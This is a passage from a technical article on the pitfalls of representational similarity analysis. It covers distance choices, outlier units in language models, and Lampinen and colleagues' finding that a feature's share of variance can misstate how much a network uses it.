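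Real images aren't designed to imitate a brain, so in their last experiment Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, using only the hierarchy of the categories. Pixels for living things were close together and far from those for inanimate objects, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Across five such arrangements, the networks on average matched human IT responses to 92 images as well as an ordinary network did, and random positions gave significantly lower scores. Such a match requires only a feature that is more alike in related categories, as colour, texture and outline probably are. The experiment doesn't show that such a feature explains any published match between a network and a brain, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge.

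*Statistical inference on representational geometries*, from RSA proponents in Kriegeskorte's laboratory, addresses part of the problem by treating the stimuli, as well as the subjects, as random samples, so that conclusions extend to the population from which the stimuli came. This guards against an accidental confound in a small stimulus set, but not against one present throughout the population. A defender of RSA could also reply that the geometry is the representation, so the pixel network and the ordinary one do represent those images alike. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the match would still disappear with other stimuli, and that psychologists and neuroscientists usually want to know which features of the image a system responds to.

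A better remedy is to design the stimuli. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, ask for more RSA studies that manipulate images to test a theory. Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature images, for example, vary shape, texture and colour independently.

### What each distance discards

Even with independent features, different distances can give opposite answers. Suppose three units respond to four stimuli as follows:

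| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dim circle | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dim square | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| bright circle | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| bright square | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Brightness multiplies the whole pattern by four, while shape decides which of the first two units responds more. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two patterns, so it ignores their lengths. Correlation distance first subtracts each pattern's own average over units, so it also ignores any constant added to all units. The RSA scores for the two features are:

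| Distance | Brightness | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 0.85 | −0.27 |
| Cosine | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correlation | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cosine, after subtracting each unit's mean over stimuli | 0.92 | −0.30 |

With Euclidean distance the layer seems to encode mainly brightness, and with cosine or correlation distance only shape. The last row shows that subtracting each unit's mean, a routine preprocessing step, can reverse the result again. It moves the origin, which leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but alters every angle. Ramirez (2020) found in simulations that this choice alone can create complicated-looking structure in the similarities.

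Cosine and correlation distance agree here, but they can differ. Adding 3 to every unit turns the dim circle's pattern into (5, 4, 3). The cosine distance between this pattern and the original is 0.11, while the correlation distance is 0. Correlation distance also depends on the axes. Rotating the activity space preserves Euclidean and cosine distances, but it can change each pattern's average over units, which can change the correlations between patterns. The earlier result that a dissimilarity matrix can't reveal individual units therefore doesn't hold exactly for correlation distance.

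Noise-normalised distance, also called Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to directions in which responses to the same stimulus vary a lot. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of that noise,

$$d^2(s,t)=(x_s-x_t)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x_s-x_t).$$

For example, if one feature changes one unit by 3 and a second feature changes another unit by 1, their squared Euclidean distances are 9 and 1. If the units have independent noise with standard deviations of 3 and 0.2, the normalised squared distances are 1 and 25. With Gaussian noise, the earlier formula for the best probe accuracy becomes $\Phi(d/2)$, which is 69% for the first feature and 99.4% for the second. Normalising by the noise therefore changes the Euclidean distance from a measure of how much variance a feature produces to a measure of how easily each pair can be decoded.

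Noise also inflates squared distances, because a squared random error is never negative. The crossnobis distance, a cross-validated version of the Mahalanobis distance, avoids this bias by multiplying the differences measured in two independent recordings, whose errors cancel on average. Most trained networks give the same response each time they see the same input, so the analyst has to decide what counts as noise, which could be the variation among images of the same object.

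Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that correlation and Euclidean distance pick out different mechanisms, and that nothing settles which one is relevant to recognising objects. That is a fair criticism of studies that pick a distance by convention. In an artificial network, though, the next computation can sometimes determine which distance is relevant. LayerNorm, for example, subtracts a pattern's mean and divides the result by the pattern's standard deviation. If we ignore the learned scaling that follows, the squared Euclidean distance between two normalised patterns of $p$ units with correlation $r$ is $2p(1-r)$, so the next block receives only the differences that correlation distance measures.

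### Units with very large activity

In language models, a few units can account for almost all of the distance. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021, *All Bark and No Bite*) studied four models with 768 units per layer, using 500,000 pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia. They calculated how much each unit contributed to the average cosine similarity, then removed the largest contributors and checked how well the remaining units predicted the original similarities.

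| Model and layer | Average similarity due to top unit | Due to top three | Variance in similarity explained without top unit | Without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 3% | 8% | over 99% | 99% |

Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed pattern, doesn't have this problem, but in the later layers of the other models, between one and five units determined which tokens looked similar. Euclidean distance can also depend on a few units. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances computed without the three highest-variance units explained only 0.2% of the variation in the original distances. The effect varies by layer, and in BERT's last layer, distances computed the same way explained 99%.

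Many of these units mainly register whether a token is a full stop or the first in the text. Timkey and van Schijndel set each unit in the last four layers to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the units that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on predictions. BERT showed a smaller mismatch between units' influence on similarity and their influence on predictions.

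Standardising a unit means subtracting its mean over stimuli and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this against four datasets of human similarity ratings for word pairs. Standardising improved the match in every layer except BERT's early ones. Earlier work had found that the last layers match human ratings poorly, but after standardising they matched about as well as the middle layers, or better, so they already contained the information about word meaning. Removing the top seven principal components, the directions of greatest variance, also generally helped, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

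One drawback of standardising is that the resulting geometry depends on how features are distributed across units, as well as on the original geometry. In the earlier layer with units $3a$ and $b$, standardising gives the two features equal shares of the variance. In the rotated version of that layer, both units already have the same variance, so standardising only divides every squared distance by 5, and $a$ keeps its 90% share. Two layers with identical geometry can therefore have different geometries after standardising. Standardising also gives a unit that contains only noise as much weight as any other.

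The correction has to be applied before the distances are computed. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) points out that linearly rescaling a finished dissimilarity matrix can't change its correlation with another matrix.

Newer models have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found massive activations in 20 of 24 recent open models. They defined these as values above 100 that are also more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. The peaks they list for individual models range from 122 to 696,320. In Qwen3-8B, the peak is 17,664 and the median for that token is 3.14. That peak adds about 312 million to the squared length of the pattern, while 10,000 units at the median would together add only about 99,000.

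Unlike Timkey and van Schijndel's units, massive activations occur only at certain tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) locates them at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Their effect on an RSA therefore depends on which tokens the analyst uses. For example, one unit might have a value of 17,664 at the first token of every sentence. If the analyst averaged activity over each sentence, that unit's average would be about 1,766 for a ten-token sentence and 883 for a twenty-token one, so the distances would mostly reflect differences in sentence length.

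These values are also why some layers seem to have very few dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that layers with very large activations need only one or two principal components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while models whose activations grow gradually need hundreds. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), massive activations are the main cause of this compression.

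Some of these units are useful to the network. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that units with extreme values for most inputs in the last layer help models to predict frequent words. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the massive activations reappeared inside it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that removing them can make a model worse, but they may not be indispensable, since it also reports that another team changed the optimiser and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters without the usual outliers. An analyst who standardises the units to stop a few from dominating can learn about the features in the others, but not how much the network relies on the units that dominated before.

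### Fixed and reweighted features

Standardising sets the weights of units without using the target. An analyst can instead fit the weights so that the layer's distances match the target as closely as possible. In the layer with units $3a$ and $b$, giving the first unit's squared differences a weight of 1/9 makes the two features equally important, and other weights can produce any ratio between them. An analysis with fitted weights therefore tests only whether a layer has the right features, while one with fixed weights also tests whether they are in the right proportions.

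Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared the two approaches on nine image classifiers with 8 to 201 layers. The target was the geometry of 62 images in the IT cortex of 24 people, measured with fMRI and crossnobis distances. For each layer, they found the first 100 principal components over 3,020 other photographs and made a dissimilarity matrix for each component. They then fitted non-negative weights to combine these matrices and tested the result on images and people left out of the fit. In both approaches, they also fitted a weight for each whole layer.

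On average, the trained networks explained about a fifth of the explainable variance with fixed features and 48% with reweighted ones. Reweighting also reduced the number of network pairs that differed by more than the normal variation between people from 8 of 36 to none. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training on object recognition gives networks suitable features, but not in the proportions found in the brain. Because there were only 62 images and the recordings were noisy, the absence of differences after reweighting is weaker evidence than the increase in explained variance.

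The fixed score is more relevant to which features a network represents most strongly, because reweighting discards the relative strengths of those features. Those strengths may partly reflect which features were easy to learn. The reweighted score is closer to a probe, because it can bring out a feature with little variance. Neither score can simply undo the distortions that arise when a layer packs many features into few units. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a related asymmetry for CKA. A high CKA score guarantees that a ridge regression can predict one layer well from the other, but a good prediction doesn't guarantee a high CKA score.

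### Choosing between two feature models

A better fit doesn't necessarily help an analyst choose the right model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, tested this by simulating responses from a set of 20 features. They then used each method to choose between this set and another in which some of the features had been replaced. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

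When five features were replaced and the response was a weighted sum of the true features, regression was correct in 94.2% of runs and RSA with correlation distance in 91.6%, a difference that was not significant. In another simulation, the response depended on the distances between stimuli through an S-shaped curve. Regression was correct in 95.9% of runs, while RSA was correct in 99.0% with correlation distance but only 83.4% with Euclidean distance. The choice of distance thus mattered more than the choice between regression and RSA.

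Features with no effect on the response also influenced RSA. When Gao and colleagues raised the correlations among ten such features from 0.2 to 0.8, RSA's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 76.1%, while regression's accuracy barely changed. Regression can give irrelevant features a weight near zero, but fixed RSA includes them in every distance.

Gao and colleagues also simulated fMRI recordings with 121 voxels and replaced only one feature. In this simulation, they added pattern component modelling (PCM), which predicts the covariance between responses to different stimuli and measures how probable the data are under each feature set. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with 200 stimuli and high noise.

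| Noise in the voxels | Regression | RSA, correlation distance | RSA, squared Euclidean | RSA, crossnobis | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 92.3 | 91.4 | 63.2 | 62.3 | 94.7 |
| Correlated between nearby voxels | 86.5 | 88.2 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 98.4 |

PCM did best with correlated noise, but part of its advantage may come from an estimate of the noise covariance. Gao and colleagues obtained this estimate from 600 separate noise-only measurements and used it only for PCM and crossnobis. Crossnobis did better than squared Euclidean distance only when the noise was correlated, and it did much worse than correlation distance whether or not the noise was correlated.

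Reweighting did not make either RSA scoring method better at identifying the true model. With little noise, fitting a weight from each feature to each voxel raised the true model's correlation with the data from 0.367 to 0.616 and the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585, so the gap between them shrank slightly. With high, correlated noise, reweighting lowered the share of correct choices from 72.8% to 67.6%.

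In real data on how quickly people recognise 4,026 English words, a model based on word frequency outperformed one based on emotional meaning under every method. In random samples of 50 words, it did so 99.0% of the time with regression and 72.8% of the time with RSA using correlation distance. Rotating the features to their principal components added no information, but it raised the RSA percentage to 99.0% because correlation distance depends on the axes.

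### Checks to report

- Report how strongly the model matrices correlate with each other, and include matrices for features of no interest. *Beyond Language* (2026), a study of language models, tests a matrix based on token count and other surface properties alongside its matrices for meaning and form.
- Test significance by shuffling stimuli, not pairs. Fifty stimuli give 1,225 distances, but these are not independent, because each stimulus contributes to 49 of them. *Beyond Language* shuffles the stimulus labels 1,000 times and recomputes the score each time.
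- Leave the diagonal zeros out of the correlation. For the four coloured shapes, including them would change the correlation between the colour and shape matrices from −0.5 to 0. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) adds that the diagonal should really show how reliably a stimulus produces the same pattern, which researchers seldom estimate.
- Give the score for more than one distance and state any mean subtraction. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) uses both cosine and Euclidean distance, compares five model matrices, and fixed the order of the main comparisons in advance.
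- State how much of the distance comes from the few largest units, and repeat the analysis without them. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five units with the highest variance before computing CKA, and *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) removes leading principal components before RSA.
- Check whether the agreement comes from similar or dissimilar stimuli. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a version of RSA that keeps the ranks of the distances but varies the weight of each pair.
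- If the analysis fits weights, report the fixed score as well, and test both on new stimuli. Rival models need the same fitting procedure.

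## Measuring how much of the geometry a feature occupies

Even with independent features and a well-chosen distance, an RSA score depends heavily on how much of the layer's variance each feature accounts for. An analyst can measure this share directly, but it doesn't necessarily reflect how well the network computes the feature. A network can compute two features equally well even when one accounts for ten times as much variance as the other.

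### Calculating the share

If $x_s$ is the activity pattern for stimulus $s$, $\hat x_s$ is the pattern that a linear regression predicts from the value of feature $f$, and $\bar x$ is the average pattern, the variance explained by the feature is

$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\sum_s\lVert x_s-\hat x_s\rVert^2}{\sum_s\lVert x_s-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

Lampinen and colleagues fit the regression on one set of stimuli and calculate $R_f^2$ on another, so the result can fall slightly below zero for a feature that has no effect on the layer.

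For a feature with two values, the regression predicts each stimulus's pattern as the average pattern of all stimuli with the same value. If a proportion $p$ of the stimuli have the feature, and the two average patterns are a distance $d$ apart, the feature accounts for a variance of $p(1-p)d^2$. Dividing this by the layer's total variance gives the feature's share.

The layer's share is a weighted average of the shares for its units:

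$$R_f^2=\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}\,R_{f,i}^2,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of unit $i$ and $R_{f,i}^2$ is the part of it that the feature explains. For feature $a$ in the earlier layer with units $3a$ and $b$, shares of 100% and 0% average to 90%, because the first unit has nine tenths of the variance.

### From shares to RSA scores

Suppose a layer encodes several independent features. Each has two equally common values and moves the activity pattern by $+\delta_k$ or $-\delta_k$ along its own direction, at right angles to the others. Two stimuli that differ in feature $k$ are then $2\delta_k$ apart along that direction. If $m_k(s,t)$ is the entry for stimuli $s$ and $t$ in the feature's model matrix (1 if they differ, 0 if not), the squared distance is

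$$d^2(s,t)=\sum_k 4\delta_k^2\,m_k(s,t)=4V\sum_k v_k\,m_k(s,t),$$

where $V$ is the total variance and $v_k=\delta_k^2/V$ is the feature's share of it. The dissimilarity matrix is therefore a sum of the model matrices, weighted by variance share.

In a large stimulus set, half of all pairs differ in any given feature, so the entries of each model matrix have a variance of 1/4. Entries for different features are uncorrelated. The covariance between the weighted sum and $m_k$ is then $v_k/4$, and the variance of the weighted sum is $\sum_j v_j^2/4$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the RSA score for feature $k$:

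$$\rho_k=\frac{v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}.$$

| Shares of variance | RSA score, larger feature | RSA score, smaller feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 99% and 1% | over 0.999 | 0.01 |

The squares of the scores add up to 1, so a feature's score falls when another feature's variance grows, even if its own encoding stays the same. Using unsquared distances weakens this effect slightly. With shares of 90% and 10% of the variance, they give scores of 0.96 and 0.22.

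A similar formula applies to two layers that encode the same features with shares $v_k$ and $w_k$. Their dissimilarity matrices correlate at

$$\frac{\sum_k v_k w_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}}.$$

A layer with shares of 90% and 10% therefore scores 0.99 when compared with a layer that encodes only the first feature, and 0.11 when compared with one that encodes only the second.

### A network with an easy and a hard task

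Lampinen and colleagues tested how large these differences become in trained networks. They trained small networks with four hidden layers to report two features of a list of binary inputs, through separate outputs. The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is the parity of four other inputs, meaning whether an odd number of them are on. Parity is hard because knowing any three of the four inputs gives no information about it. The remaining inputs are random and irrelevant to both tasks. The main runs used four copies of the easy input, to match the number of inputs that determine parity. Using a single copy shrank the gap between the features only slightly.

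The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately and parity much later. By the end of training, they computed both perfectly on held-out inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last hidden layer, which has 64 units. The outputs are weighted sums of these units, so both features have the same role after this layer, and a linear readout recovers both without error.

In their 2025 perspective, *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues report that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and parity for around 5%. If the two features lie in perpendicular directions, the formula above gives parity an RSA score of at most about 0.10. An analyst with only the dissimilarity matrix could easily conclude that the network ignores parity, although half of its outputs depend on it.

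The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it. It grew most while the network was improving fastest on parity, the hard feature, so learning parity increased the variance of the easy feature.

### Training order and the many ways to compute parity

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the easy feature dominates simply because the network learns it first. They trained some networks on one feature until they had mastered it, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with parity narrowed the gap but did not close it. Parity had more variance at first, but the easy feature overtook it soon after the network began training on the easy feature.

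Part of the remaining gap comes from the fact that a network can compute parity in several ways. The simplest case is the parity of two inputs, known as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is on. Here are two invented layers that each compute it with two units:

| x | y | XOR | Layer 1: only x | Layer 1: only y | Layer 2: at least one | Layer 2: not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
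| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the two units of layer 1 gives XOR exactly, and so does adding the two units of layer 2 and subtracting 1. Yet XOR explains only a third of the variance in either layer. In layer 1, the other two thirds depend on which of the inputs is on when only one is. In layer 2, they depend on whether both inputs are on or both are off. Layer 1 gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same pattern, while layer 2 gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same pattern. With the four input combinations as stimuli, the two dissimilarity matrices have a correlation of −1, although both layers do nothing but compute XOR. (In a large random sample, where combinations repeat, it is −0.14.)

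Training also produces such alternatives. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden units on XOR from random starting weights. They obtained six distinct solutions in two families, and solutions from different families had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices.

To allow for these alternatives, Lampinen and colleagues changed the regression, giving each of the 16 combinations of the four parity inputs its own label and measuring how much variance the labels explained together. Any function of the four inputs is a weighted sum of these labels, so the result includes every intermediate step that uses only those inputs. In the XOR example, this regression would raise the share of variance explained from a third to 100%.

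This correction left a large gap when the networks had learned both features at once. When the networks had learned parity first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the parity inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature. So the gap seems to result from learning order and from the variety of ways to represent parity. The correction was possible only because the researchers knew which inputs mattered, and researchers rarely know this for a language model or a brain.

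### How common a feature is

Rare features also explain a smaller share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute two easy and two hard features. One feature of each difficulty was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks computed all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than equally difficult common ones.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more updates during training, so the network learns them earlier. But some of the difference in variance between common and rare features follows from the formula $p(1-p)d^2$. A feature present in 10% of stimuli has a variance of $0.09d^2$, compared with $0.25d^2$ for one present in half. The rare feature would therefore have 36% as much variance even if the distance $d$ between the averages were the same for both. An analyst comparing how strongly a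 layer encodes a rare and a common feature should report $d$ as well as the variance.

### Principal components

Many analysts start by plotting a layer's activity along its first two principal components. Lampinen and colleagues found that, for a network trained on the easy feature and parity, this plot shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The plot doesn't show parity, which appears only along the third component. As they added more easy features, parity moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components.

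They also deleted components from a trained network's activity and computed the last layer's outputs from the rest. With only the top two components, the network was still perfect on the easy feature, but it was at chance on parity until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, performance on the easy feature fell first. A simplified model that keeps only the top components may therefore lose a computation that the full network performs without error.

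### Networks that look alike and networks that compute alike

Lampinen and colleagues next used RSA to compare many networks. They trained five networks to compute each pair of features, with features ranging from single inputs to parity. Networks that computed two parities scored as less similar to each other than to networks that computed only simple features, whereas a measure of functional similarity would give the highest scores to networks trained on the same pair. Cosine distance and rank correlation gave similar results.

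In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues show that a network that computes both an easy and a hard feature looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. Hermann and Lampinen had reported the same pattern in 2020. The formula above for two layers predicts this pattern when the easy feature has most of the variance.

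The formula does not explain why networks trained only on the hard feature do not look particularly similar to each other. If each network represented parity as a single direction, their similarity scores would be close to 1. They probably compute parity through different intermediate steps, as the two XOR layers do, and those steps account for much of the distance between them.

### The same imbalance in single units

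Lampinen and colleagues calculated how much variance each feature explained in each of one network's 64 units. The easy feature explained more variance than parity in most units, including most of those that encoded parity. The units in which parity explained the most variance at the end of training were those in which the easy feature had explained the most early on, and their response to the easy feature grew further as the network learned parity.

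Only some units acquired any signal about parity. A few units, which had started with at least as much signal about the parity inputs as about the easy input, became somewhat more selective for the parity inputs. Many units also responded to inputs that were irrelevant to both tasks. Across ten networks, harder features had sparser representations, meaning that a classifier trained to decode them concentrated its weights on fewer units. An analyst who labelled each unit by the feature that explains most of its variance would find many easy units and very few parity units.

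This network prioritises the easy feature in the first two senses, since the feature affects more units and explains more of the layer's variance. But the unit analysis is not independent evidence for the layer result. A feature's share of the layer's variance is a weighted average of its shares in the individual units, so if the easy feature explains more variance than parity in every unit, it must also explain more in the layer. Neither analysis involves the weights that connect the layer to the output, so the two would agree whatever the output used.

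Readout weights can easily make up for a difference in variance. If the easy feature accounts for 50% of the variance and parity for 5%, the average patterns for the easy feature's two values lie about 3.2 times as far apart as those for parity. A readout with weights 3.2 times as large along the parity direction would separate the two values of each feature equally well at the output.

The unit analysis also shows that the network has not divided the two features between separate groups of units. A layer with 60 units for the easy feature and four for parity could have had the same shares of variance. Testing whether the network uses parity requires a different measurement, such as the network's accuracy or the effect of an intervention.

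### Steering the output

Perfect accuracy already shows that the output depends on parity. To test whether the output depends on the directions the regression identified, Lampinen and colleagues changed the activity of one trained network. They subtracted the pattern the regression predicts when a feature is absent from the pattern it predicts when the feature is present. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference vector to or from the layer's activity for every test stimulus, and checked how the network's answers changed. Researchers also use this method, called steering, to alter the behaviour of language models.

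Moving along the easy feature's vector flipped the network's answer about that feature for every stimulus without changing any answer about parity. Moving along the parity vector flipped the answers about parity, and changed those about the easy feature only when the move was extremely large. The network therefore uses both features in the fourth, causal sense, despite the tenfold difference in variance. Flipping the answers about parity took a smaller move because the patterns for the two parity groups lie closer together.

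The test shows that each direction is sufficient to control its own output. It does not rule out contributions from other, weaker signals, since a strong intervention can overwhelm them.

The difference in variance does affect what a new readout learns from the layer. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activity of finished networks, using labels that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. They then tested the classifiers on stimuli where the two features disagreed. The classifiers relied on both features about equally if both had been weak predictors in training, but mostly on the easy one if both had been strong predictors. Variance therefore helps predict what a new readout will use, though it is a poor guide to what the existing output uses.

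### Other networks and exceptions

Lampinen and colleagues found similar differences in transformers trained to answer several questions about a sequence of letters or words. Just before the output, simpler features generally explained more variance, as did features the model had to report earlier in its answer. The number of possible answers also mattered. In models that analysed English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural.

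Simple features do not always account for a larger share of the variance. In one experiment, networks classified the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, shape accounted for the most, although these networks too learned colour first and shape last. The bias toward shape weakened when the researchers reduced the number of classes for each feature from ten to two. When they also added two irrelevant objects to each image, the bias shifted to colour and texture.

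Dropout can also reverse the result in the small networks trained on parity. With the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, parity ended up with slightly more variance than the easy feature. This happened only at the very end of training, and the easy feature still dominated when the networks were 90% to 95% accurate on parity. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature kept the larger share at every dropout rate that allowed the networks to learn. Transformers also showed consistent differences with dropout, so the reversal may be less likely in larger models.

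These networks are small and their tasks artificial, but a standard image classifier provides related evidence. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each a direction in the activity of the second-to-last layer. It measured a feature's complexity by how late in the network linear probes could decode it. Colour detectors, such as those for grass and sky, were among the simplest features, and detectors for parts of objects were among the most complex. The network learned simple features earlier in training, and they tended to have more influence on its decisions.

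The last finding differs from the parity result of Lampinen and colleagues, where the outputs needed both features equally, so the difference in variance did not reflect a difference in use. Researchers don't control which features an ImageNet classifier needs, and Fel and colleagues found that it depended less on the complex ones. Variance may therefore be a better guide to causal use in such a classifier than in the small networks, but the analyst would have to check.

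### Identical outputs from different geometries

A feature's share of the variance can in principle take almost any value without affecting the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network turns an input $x$ into the hidden pattern $W_1x$ and then into the output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels. Unlike a rotation, $Q$ can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the distances between hidden patterns.

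For example, a network with hidden units $3a$ and $b$ can output $a$ and $b$ using weights of 1/3 and 1. A network with hidden units $a$ and $3b$ can produce the same outputs using weights of 1 and 1/3. Feature $a$'s share is 90% in the first network and 10% in the second, even though their outputs are identical.

Braun and colleagues describe four groups of networks that all reach the lowest possible error on the training data. In the table, $X$ contains all the training inputs.

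| Solution | Quantity it minimises, besides the error | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General | none | nearly arbitrary |
| Least squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | fixed by the training data |

The first two groups allow so much freedom that one network solves a task about the relations among 16 items while its hidden patterns, plotted together, form a picture of an elephant. In the last two groups, the hidden patterns can still rotate, but their inner products cannot change.

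Comparing networks is therefore informative only if one knows which group they belong to. Braun and colleagues simulated networks drifting at random through solutions to a small task. RSA scores involving least-squares networks fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks with the same function. Scores between the two kinds of minimum-norm network stayed constant but were imperfect even when the function was the same. How accurately a linear regression predicted one network's hidden activity from another's also depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks shared a function.

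The same analysis suggests why real networks might have a geometry that reflects their task. Random errors in $W_2$ do more damage when the hidden activity is large, and random errors in $W_1$ do more damage when $W_2$ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the networks that best withstand errors in their weights are exactly those with the minimum representation norm. Noise in the inputs instead favours the least-squares group, whose geometry is still nearly arbitrary, and good performance on new data doesn't restrict the geometry either.

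One can also calculate the shares for a minimum-representation-norm network that outputs two independent features, one $c$ times as large as the other. If a feature has a hidden variance of $h^2$, an output of size $c$ needs a squared readout weight of $c^2/h^2$. The total penalty on hidden variance and readout weights is lowest when $h^2$ is proportional to $c$. Two outputs of equal size therefore get 50% each, and a threefold difference in size gives 75% and 25%. By this principle, the easy feature and parity should have had equal shares in the last hidden layer. They did not, so the trained networks probably did not minimize this penalty. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because a network limited to weighted sums cannot compute parity.

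Braun and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They deliberately adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted label the same for every training image. Ordinary training from small initial weights gave a geometry that reflected the digits, so the elephant geometry is possible but not what training normally produces.

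Theiss and colleagues showed that, in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of weight changes that preserve the output can alter hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units. Duplication alone can change each feature's share of the variance. If the layer with units $3a$ and $b$ had nine copies of $b$, each with a ninth of the original outgoing weight, the output would be the same, but each feature would have 50% of the variance. Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which choosing the weights with the smallest norm removes this freedom and gives each feature a weight that reflects its contribution to the output.

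*Contravariance Theory* draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same decomposition. It separates the similarity matrix into a core that the task determines and a remainder that comes from duplicated, rescaled or unused units. The remainder can dominate an ordinary RSA, but there are procedures for removing it. Removing it would help with copies of a unit, but would not necessarily make the two XOR layers more similar, since neither has a spare unit.

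Braun and colleagues' result is compatible with Almudévar and Ortega's finding that similar representations are sufficient for similar function, because the two address different questions. Almudévar and Ortega ask what a suitable readout could recover from a layer, which is the same for layers that can be reconstructed from each other. Braun and colleagues ask what the network outputs, which also depends on its actual readout, so two networks with identical hidden patterns can compute different functions.

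### Computing on encrypted data

*Representation biases* uses homomorphic encryption as an extreme case of activity that reveals nothing about the computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that is still encrypted. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the calculation on the original data.

In a simple scheme for XOR, a system encrypts the bit $a$ by storing its XOR with a random key bit $k$, and encrypts $b$ the same way with another random key bit, $m$. The XOR of the two stored bits is then the XOR of $a$ and $b$, encrypted with the XOR of $k$ and $m$. If the keys change at random from one stimulus to the next, the stored bits are uncorrelated with $a$, $b$ and the answer. Each of these features would explain 0% of the variance, and a probe on the stored bits would perform at chance, but the system would still compute XOR correctly every time.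 Fully homomorphic schemes extend this to any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

A system can therefore compute with a feature without representing it in an easily readable form. But a network whose output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer must have the answer in linearly readable form by that layer, so only earlier layers could represent it less readably. Homomorphic encryption is also too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may push brains and neural networks towards simpler representations, which would help explain why their representations often resemble each other.

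### Whether "bias" is the right word

The large share of variance that an easy feature takes up is arguably not a bias. Parity and a single input are different functions, so it is not surprising that a network represents them differently. The difference also affects, for example, how large a change is needed to flip an answer and what later classifiers learn. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, but reply that the bias that matters is in the conclusions analysts draw when they treat variance as a measure of importance.

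This seems right. The regression measures variance correctly, but a feature's share of the variance need not match how much the network uses it. The mistake is inferring the fourth meaning of "prioritises" from the second without a test.

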